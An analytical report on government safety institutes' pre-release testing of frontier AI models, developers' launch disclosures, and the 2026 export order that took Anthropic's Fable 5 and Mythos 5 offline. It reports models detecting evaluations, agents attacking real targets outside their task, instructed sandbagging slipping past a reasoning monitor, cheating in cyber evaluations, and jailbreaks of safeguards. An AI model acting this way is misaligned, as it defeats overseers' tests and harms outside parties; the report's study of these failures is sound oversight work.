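Developers also keep working on a model while outsiders test it. The institutes can name the version they tested and make no claims about any other, as they did with o1, or test again, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview. A developer can ask them to rerun the tests on the final version before launch. Much of the testing is automatic, so this should take far less work than the original test, although someone still has to read the results.

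### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave better than usual when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one of its higher settings and in 51% at its highest. GPT-5.5's reasoning had done so in 28% of samples at the lower of these two settings. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

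UK AISI had the same difficulty with its simulated attacks. Astra often considered whether its environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it worked out that they were simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. The institute was running further experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

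From July 25 to 28, 2026, agents in one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations gained access to the live internet and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took two. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

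The institute's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real. UK AISI also noted in its Astra results that, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task. A model that calls its surroundings simulated in a test may therefore do the same in a real company's network.

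A model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but gives no evidence that it does so unprompted. Even so, testers can no longer count on a model's reasoning to reveal that it is holding back.

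Models can also make a test unreliable by scoring too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the testing software can score well without having the skill being tested, though its ability to find the answer that way is perhaps more worrying.

The institute has tried several remedies. In December 2025 it published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and it has since released a tool to help evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. It has also tried to hide more information about itself, but in an experiment it described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated environment still identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

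Giving an agent real internet access makes a test more realistic because the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested, but the July incident shows that this access can also make the test more dangerous. On October 1, UK AISI described new security measures for its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

### Tests that cover only part of the risk

Every test covers a small part of what a model might do. UK AISI looked for only a narrow range of bad behaviour in Astra, and warned that it could have missed other kinds. AISI also has to choose which models to test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on general-purpose language models that represent the frontier and are most likely to be used where the stakes are high. AISI might never test a specialised model from a smaller developer.

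A narrow test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The networks that Mythos Preview attacked had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once inside the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

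The model's early failure on Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control equipment, was weak evidence about how well it could attack that equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to pass through first. A power plant operator might have misread the result as reassuring.

UK AISI plans to build harder simulations with active monitoring, security software on each machine and real-time responses to attacks. These should better show how a model would perform against a well-run bank, but they will be little use for predicting what it would do to a badly run one, which the existing tests already cover.

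## How developers describe government testing when they launch a model

Customers usually learn about a government test from the company selling the model. The US institute has not named most of the models it has evaluated, and UK AISI sometimes publishes its results weeks after a launch. On launch day, the public may therefore have only the developer's description, perhaps a few paragraphs in a system card or one sentence in a blog post.

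### What the launch documents disclose

Some of these descriptions have become more detailed. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but not the results, while its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises findings from both. The table covers four launches since mid-2025 for which the developer named an institute.

| Launch | Institute | Access | Subject | Result disclosed | Who describes it |
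|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | US institute | Early access, then red-teaming after release | Security of the agent | New vulnerabilities | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | US institute | Before release, no dates | Biology and hacking | No broad gain in biology, some gain in hacking | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Before release, no dates | Hacking and safeguards | Very strong at hacking, and a universal jailbreak | OpenAI, and UK AISI on hacking |
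| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | Probably before release | Attacks on simulated networks | Yes, in the system card | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Before release, for a "limited" time | Alignment and monitoring | Attacks outside the task, and abilities that could help it evade monitoring | OpenAI, and UK AISI 25 days later |

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI post, early access helped the US institute understand how the system worked, but the institute red-teamed it only after release. "Early access" in this case did not mean that government testers had attacked the system before launch.

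Anthropic reports UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card, alongside five capability evaluations. UK AISI probably had the model before release, since system cards normally come out on launch day.

Both institutes received a version of GPT-5.5 close to the one customers would get, and another that refused fewer requests. OpenAI did not report how long the institutes had the model, though it did report that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's abilities in biology from April 2 to 9. The institutes may have asked OpenAI to leave out their dates, or the omission may have been an oversight.

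Google has often disclosed less. After it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations. According to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's role. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from April 16, did not mention outside testing, but Google added a reference to "third party external testers" twelve days later.

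That November, Google's safety documents for Gemini 3 still did not name the testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that readers could only hope safety institutes were among them. The AI Agent Index, a survey hosted by MIT, found that Google also mentions unnamed "external raters" for the Gemini app. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk, including weapons and cybersecurity, but customers cannot tell from the list which risks a government tested. Google DeepMind says Google's general policy is to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

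These omissions are weak evidence that no institute took part. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI was receiving Google DeepMind's recent core models before deployment, so a government test can take place without appearing in a model card.

The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) presents the safety assessment as the company's own. The card dates from April, a month before the US institute announced its agreement with xAI. Meta also relied on its own assessment when it described the risks of Muse Wonder in October. Microsoft's statement about the US institute concerned their agreement and was not tied to a model launch.

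An institute's name can also appear in a launch document when the institute has not tested the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' system cards and lists one company whose hacking tests ran on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software. Any company can run Inspect without showing its model to the institute.

Developers also decide whether to publish a safety report when they launch a model. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and that Google planned a fuller report only once per model family. If an institute tests a model that has no report, customers may never hear about the test.

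### "Collaborated", "tested" and "agreed"

A developer's choice of verb affects how much a reader can reasonably infer.

| Wording | What a reader can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Worked with" or "collaborated with" | The two sides had some contact | Whether the institute ran any tests |
| "Shared with" | The institute received something | Whether it was the model, some results or a document |
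| "Provided access to" | The institute could have tested the model | Whether it did, and for how long |
| "Tested by" | The institute ran tests | What it tested and what it found |
| "Found" or "judged" | The institute reached a conclusion, in the developer's words | What the developer left out |
| "Agreed" | The institute accepted some statement | Which statement, and who had the authority to accept it |

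In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that it "collaborated" with both institutes on pre-deployment testing. This wording shows that the institutes tested the model, but not who designed the tests. In the safeguards test, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI's testers tried to get the model to answer. This was sensible, since OpenAI knows best what its safeguards should block, but it limited the test to dangers that OpenAI had thought of.

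The word "shared" can be even vaguer, because it doesn't always mean that outsiders received a model to test. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it had shared details of its biological and chemical threat scenarios with "select trusted third parties" for feedback.

"Agreed" is the strongest of these words, and OpenAI does not use it for either institute's tests of GPT-5.5. A scientist might agree that a jailbreak no longer works, that a model is about as capable as its predecessor, or that the company should go ahead with the launch. Only the last resembles approval, but a developer that writes "the institute agreed" without saying what it agreed to lets readers assume that the institute supported the launch.

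### Six steps from access to approval

A developer would have to get through six steps before it could fairly claim that the government had approved a release:

1. The developer offers the institute access.
2. The institute runs its tests.
3. The results reach the developer.
4. The developer resolves any concerns.
5. The institute states a view on the release.
6. The rest of the government accepts that view.

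The process can stop after any of these steps. For example, an institute may run out of time to test, or the developer may hear about a problem and launch anyway. For GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, the public record covers only the first three steps and part of the fourth.

OpenAI reported in its launch card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked before the card was published.

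Five people might have been able to do the missing check in a week. To show with 95% confidence that the new safeguards would resist experts for at least 60 hours on average, ten times as long as before, testers would need to attack them for about 180 hours without success. This figure comes from setting e^(−T/60) equal to 0.05, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for clean tests. Even a clean result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

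OpenAI also reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's testing, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The final safeguards may well have blocked UK AISI's jailbreak too, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they did.

OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI does not attribute that judgement to either institute, and the card records no view from UK AISI on whether the launch should go ahead. The rest of the British government therefore had nothing to accept or reject, and neither did the American government.

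The sixth step would remain even if an institute endorsed a launch, because the US institute cannot waive export controls like those that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

A developer and an institute sometimes describe the same model with different emphasis. On September 1, two days before it began releasing Astra, OpenAI made the case for the launch in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company believed that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The post does not mention any government institute.

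OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a simulated hacking test, OpenAI planted bait outside the assigned task to see whether models would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

UK AISI's simulation had the opposite result. Astra attacked targets outside its task in some runs, and the institute reported on September 28 that the model did so more often than OpenAI's previous models. Both results can be right because the tests used different targets. OpenAI's bait was a piece of nearby infrastructure, while UK AISI simulated an internet full of open-source projects. A model may have learned not to attack one kind of target but still attack the other.

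To its credit, OpenAI published UK AISI's finding in the system card. But the card's account of the test includes no comparison with earlier models, and the seven-point safety overview at the top omits the test. UK AISI may have made the comparison only after the launch, in which case OpenAI could not have included it. Either way, customers who relied on OpenAI's documents in early September would have believed that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its task, and would have learned only later that Sol had done better on this in a government test.

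Readers could also easily misremember the Astra card as reporting that UK AISI found no serious jailbreaks. Four private organisations did that testing, and they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK AISI results in the card concern alignment and monitoring, and the institute "makes no claims" about how well people can monitor the model overall.

On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

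### How a developer can wrongly believe that an institute agrees

If a developer says an institute agreed with its launch and the institute denies it, both could be sincere, though one may be lying. The explanations below are inferences from how the testing works, because the exchanges that would confirm them are private.

Engineers at the developer and the institute may get on well. The summary of OpenAI's 2025 post describes rapid feedback and evaluators who worked with the company to find and fix vulnerabilities in real time. After a few weeks of this, the two groups probably feel like one team. If a tester writes "great, that fixes it" about a patch, an engineer may tell her manager that the institute is happy with the patch, and the manager may then tell the chief executive that it is happy with the model.

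Something similar happens when a company writes a system card. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi accepts that public documents have to condense what happened, but argues that a reader should still be able to follow the main steps from a test to its result, then to a risk threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Without those steps, an evaluation starts to serve more as reassurance than as evidence. An executive who hears only that "testing went well" can't follow them either.

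A developer can also easily mistake an institute's silence for approval. A product manager might email the institute on Thursday to say that the launch is on Tuesday and ask for any concerns. Among colleagues, no reply by Monday would normally mean that the launch can go ahead. But the institute's scientist may still be running tests, have a classified result that she can't put in an email, or think that the launch date isn't her responsibility.

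The feedback a developer does receive may cover only a few risks. OpenAI reports that the US institute's tests of GPT-5.5 did not indicate a "broad increase" in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had built to be helpful without the usual refusals. An executive could reasonably find this reassuring, but it does not mean that officials were comfortable with the older model. The lack of a "broad" increase also does not rule out a worrying increase in a narrow area, and a comparison of biological capabilities gives no information about loss of control.

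Finally, the government specialists a developer deals with cannot speak for the whole government. They may have no say over export controls or military purchasing, and may never have discussed the launch with anyone who does. The US institute ran its biology tests with other government partners, whom OpenAI did not name. A developer that has shown its model to specialists from several agencies may feel that it has told the whole government and heard no objection.

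These misunderstandings are more likely because the developer wants to launch. It could check its understanding by writing to the institute, "We understand that you have no objection to a release on Tuesday. Is that right?" The institute would probably answer that it does not take positions on releases. That would disappoint the developer, but it is better to find out before the launch.

### The developers' defence

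Developers can fairly object that critics are punishing them for being open, since they don't have to disclose that a government review took place. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares developers' documents with US federal guidance and finds no single standard that they must meet, although the guidance favours claims that readers can trace to evidence. OpenAI could have left the jailbreak that UK AISI found out of the GPT-5.5 card, and few people outside the company would have known that a fix to its safeguards was unverified.

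Governments are also responsible for much of the secrecy. UK AISI, for example, withheld its 2024 biology findings from the public. A developer may want to publish more but have no right to.

The defence is strong for details that could help someone build a weapon, but weaker for basic facts such as who tested the model, on what subjects and for how long. OpenAI named both institutes and summarised a sensitive biology test in a few sentences, so other developers could probably name their testers too. If the government objects even to that, a developer can still say that it left something out at the government's request, unless the request itself is secret.

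A developer's account is most credible when it includes something embarrassing, as the GPT-5.5 card does, which the company had an obvious reason to leave out. It is also more credible when the institute can contradict it in public. UK AISI publishes enough of its own results that misreporting them would be risky for a developer. The US institute publishes less about individual American models, so readers have fewer ways to check a developer's favorable summary of its tests. Even an accurate summary is only evidence of what the institute told the developer, and does not amount to the institute's approval.

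Mowshowitz suggests that known outside testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on launch day and say they have no drastic objection, even if their full reports take longer. An institute could confirm the facts in a sentence giving the dates, the version and the subjects it tested. Publicly saying it has no drastic objection would be harder for a government body, because that would come close to the verdict on release that both institutes have avoided giving.

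## The export control directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after testers from the US government and UK AISI had tried to break its safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an order that forced the company to switch it off. The case is the closest test so far of whether cooperation with the institutes protects a release, but most accounts of what happened inside the government come from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic.

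### What Anthropic and the government knew at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable was for everyone, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Fable uses classifiers to detect misuse. When one flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

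Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours testing the safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The external organisations it engaged had not found one either, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic thought such jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect in time.

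To its credit, Anthropic included the caveat about UK AISI in its launch post. Testers who make progress in a short time might well succeed with more time, so a careful reader would have expected someone to find a serious weakness eventually. Anthropic left the caveat out of its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, where it wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Both posts can be accurate, but the second gives a more favorable impression of the safeguards.

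The launch post mentions the US government only in connection with Mythos 5. Anthropic added in its June 12 statement that the government had helped red-team Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 launch date and that the government "did not object". Another person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that Anthropic had received the government's approval to deploy. Anthropic made neither claim itself, and no official has publicly confirmed an approval.

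### June 11 and 12

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, June 11. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

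At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could get around the safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and that the caller gave no further details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

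David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. If the company had only 90 minutes, it probably couldn't have built a proper fix, since its eventual classifier came out more than two weeks later. The practical choice was whether to pause Fable while engineers worked on one. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an Anthropic source denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, which may be true even if it refused to pause the model.

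### The legal instrument

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, normally issues such letters, but Lutnick signed this one himself.

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

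Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, Freifeld reports. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). So Anthropic learned which legal test the government thought was met, but not the facts behind its conclusion. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

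The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Citizens and lawful residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

The directive restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect at once and covered the company's own foreign staff. An online service can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not their nationality, so Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a French engineer visiting Chicago from an American colleague at the next desk. Many requests also come from other companies' software.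 According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the controls could reach internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests on behalf of foreign employees, whom Anthropic may never see.

If the order also barred UK AISI's British testers, the people who had come closest to a universal jailbreak lost access to the model just as the government was worrying about its safeguards.

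### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers found the order hard to fit into existing law. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter does not identify the item for which Fable and Mythos supply that information.

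Even if the models are controlled technology, a user who only receives answers from them may not have received the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says are still on the BIS website. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

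Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The laboratory would not need to see Fable's weights. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this risk, because it has complained about distillation itself and gave Fable a classifier to block it. But source code can also be reconstructed from object code, and the rules still exempt object code.

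Another weakness is that the order applied to Canadians and Britons, although Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in a listed group of states. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

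Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably reduced the chance of a ruling. Doubts about the order's legality give a developer little protection anyway. Anthropic, which had a few hours and faced possible criminal penalties, complied without waiting for a court.

### Anthropic's objection

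Anthropic mainly objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its June 12 statement described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that revealed minor flaws other public models could also find. The company argued that treating such findings as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to act under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

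Anthropic gave more evidence on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit.

Anthropic also explained why a bypass isn't necessarily dangerous. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor.

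Independent experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing the company's position.

Weaker models could handle the examples in Amazon's report, but that doesn't show that the same technique would have failed on harder tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published the tests behind that claim, and the NSA has not published its own tests.

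### The government's reasons

According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He thought it hard to describe a bypass to a "cyberweapon" as anything other than serious, and said that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

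The strongest part of this case relies on Anthropic's own judgement that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, which meant Fable's safety depended on its safeguards. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that if users could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable could pose risks large enough that governments would intervene if another technology posed them. The dispute is over whether the bypass went that far.

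A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response and said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, Fox Business reports. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. White House officials called the controls a last resort, according to a Politico report cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

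Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would explain the reference to military intelligence in Lutnick's letter better than Amazon's finding does. If the report is right, Anthropic was trying to address the jailbreak while officials were also acting on suspected Chinese access.

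In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress the closest thing to an official explanation. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

### The return in two steps

On June 15, Anthropic sent a technical delegation to the Commerce Department to meet with CAISI researchers and staff from the National Cyber Director's office. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

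Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back online first. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted the classifiers. Mythos already had a short list of customers, so officials could approve them by name, which they could not do for Fable's users.

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

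OpenAI was also releasing a model that day. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying that it was limiting the launch to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, a point that reports of GPT-5.6's wider release in July had left open. Officials were therefore restricting more than one company's models by late June.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on July 1. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable had been on the market for about three days before they began.

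Lutnick also posted on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. This is the clearest public use of "approve" by an American official about a particular model. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary with power over exports, used the word three weeks after the launch to describe lifting his own restrictions.

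### What CAISI is supposed to have said

According to Anthropic's June 30 post, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on June 9, the Commerce Department's own testers had rated the safeguards highly before the Commerce Secretary forced the model offline.

CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement about the safeguards. The lack of a statement is weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because administration officials had reportedly told the institute in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety notes. Anthropic also had good reason to be careful, because it was describing the views of Commerce Department staff on the day the department lifted its controls, and a false claim could have seriously harmed the company. CAISI's researchers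 therefore probably did say something favourable.

It is less clear what they said and when. Anthropic attributes the view to "researchers", which could mean the institute's formal conclusion or the opinion of a few scientists in a meeting. It does not say when the old safeguards were tested, which may have been before the launch or after June 12, when the government was investigating the bypass. It also does not explain whether "extraordinarily strong" means strong compared with other companies' safeguards or strong enough for a model with Mythos's abilities.

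Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the words "extraordinarily strong" to CAISI's researchers, but they are Anthropic's summary of what the researchers thought. A reader of the magazine would reasonably believe that the institute itself had issued a very favorable verdict.

### One department, two conclusions

CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so any disagreement between them would be within one department. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of the models, he said that assessing them was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not say that CAISI had assessed the bypass before the letter went out, or that it had recommended the controls. Press accounts mention only one check before the letter, by the NSA.

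If CAISI was satisfied and Lutnick acted anyway, he may still have trusted its tests. CAISI could measure how hard the safeguards were to break, but even with good results, the secretary had to decide how much risk to accept if somebody broke them, and he may have known things about Chinese access that the testers did not.

In late June, while the government was deciding whether to let Fable return, Axios reported that other agencies had concluded the model could safely come back, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. A single office can apparently start or prolong a shutdown even when the others see no need for it.

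One office's support may help a developer only a little. As an invented example, suppose that five offices could each stop a release, and that each has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the developer fully wins over one office, the chance falls only to about 19%. In reality, offices influence each other, so a good report from CAISI might reassure the others, but an alarming one from the NSA might worry them just as quickly.

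### The new classifier and Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Even with a 1% failure rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would get through about 63% of the time. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus refuses those requests, the fix may have changed little about what an attacker can obtain, and may have mattered more for showing that Anthropic would respond.

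Anthropic also made broader promises on June 30.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Wider early access to major models and their safeguards, with staff to help the evaluators | How early, and which agencies |
| Information sharing | Notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for independent testing, and early copies of threat reports | What counts as significant, and any deadline |
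| Joint research | Dedicated teams, expertise and computing power for government testing | How much |
| Common standard | Work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard | Whether competitors will accept it |

It is unclear which of these promises the government demanded, but at least some were probably conditions for the models' return. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The post contains no promise from the government in exchange, whether to give notice before acting again, to share its evidence or to let CAISI's view settle the matter. Anthropic promised more of the cooperation that had failed to prevent the June 12 order, although earlier access should reveal some disagreements before customers depend on the model.

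### A scale for jailbreaks

Both sides had argued about whether the bypass was serious without an agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria, and public accounts give some idea of how Amazon's finding would score.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
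|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond what existing tools allow | Low on Anthropic's tests, with no government results published |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort to use it | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Possibly high, if the five other companies also found it, as Fox Business reported |

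The draft does not explain how to combine the scores, and the method could decide how serious this finding appears. Suppose the finding scored 1, 3, 9 and 9 out of 10. The average is 5.5, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying the scores gives 243 out of a possible 10,000, or about 2%. Multiplication seems more sensible for capability gain, because a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new does little harm however easy it is to use. But the result then depends heavily on measuring that gain correctly, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

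Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Officials issued the June order in response to a report from researchers, when no attack was known. A shared severity scale will not prevent another such order unless the government also agrees to a minimum score for issuing one, and in June it had not publicly accepted any part of the scale.

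### Why the government acted after the launch

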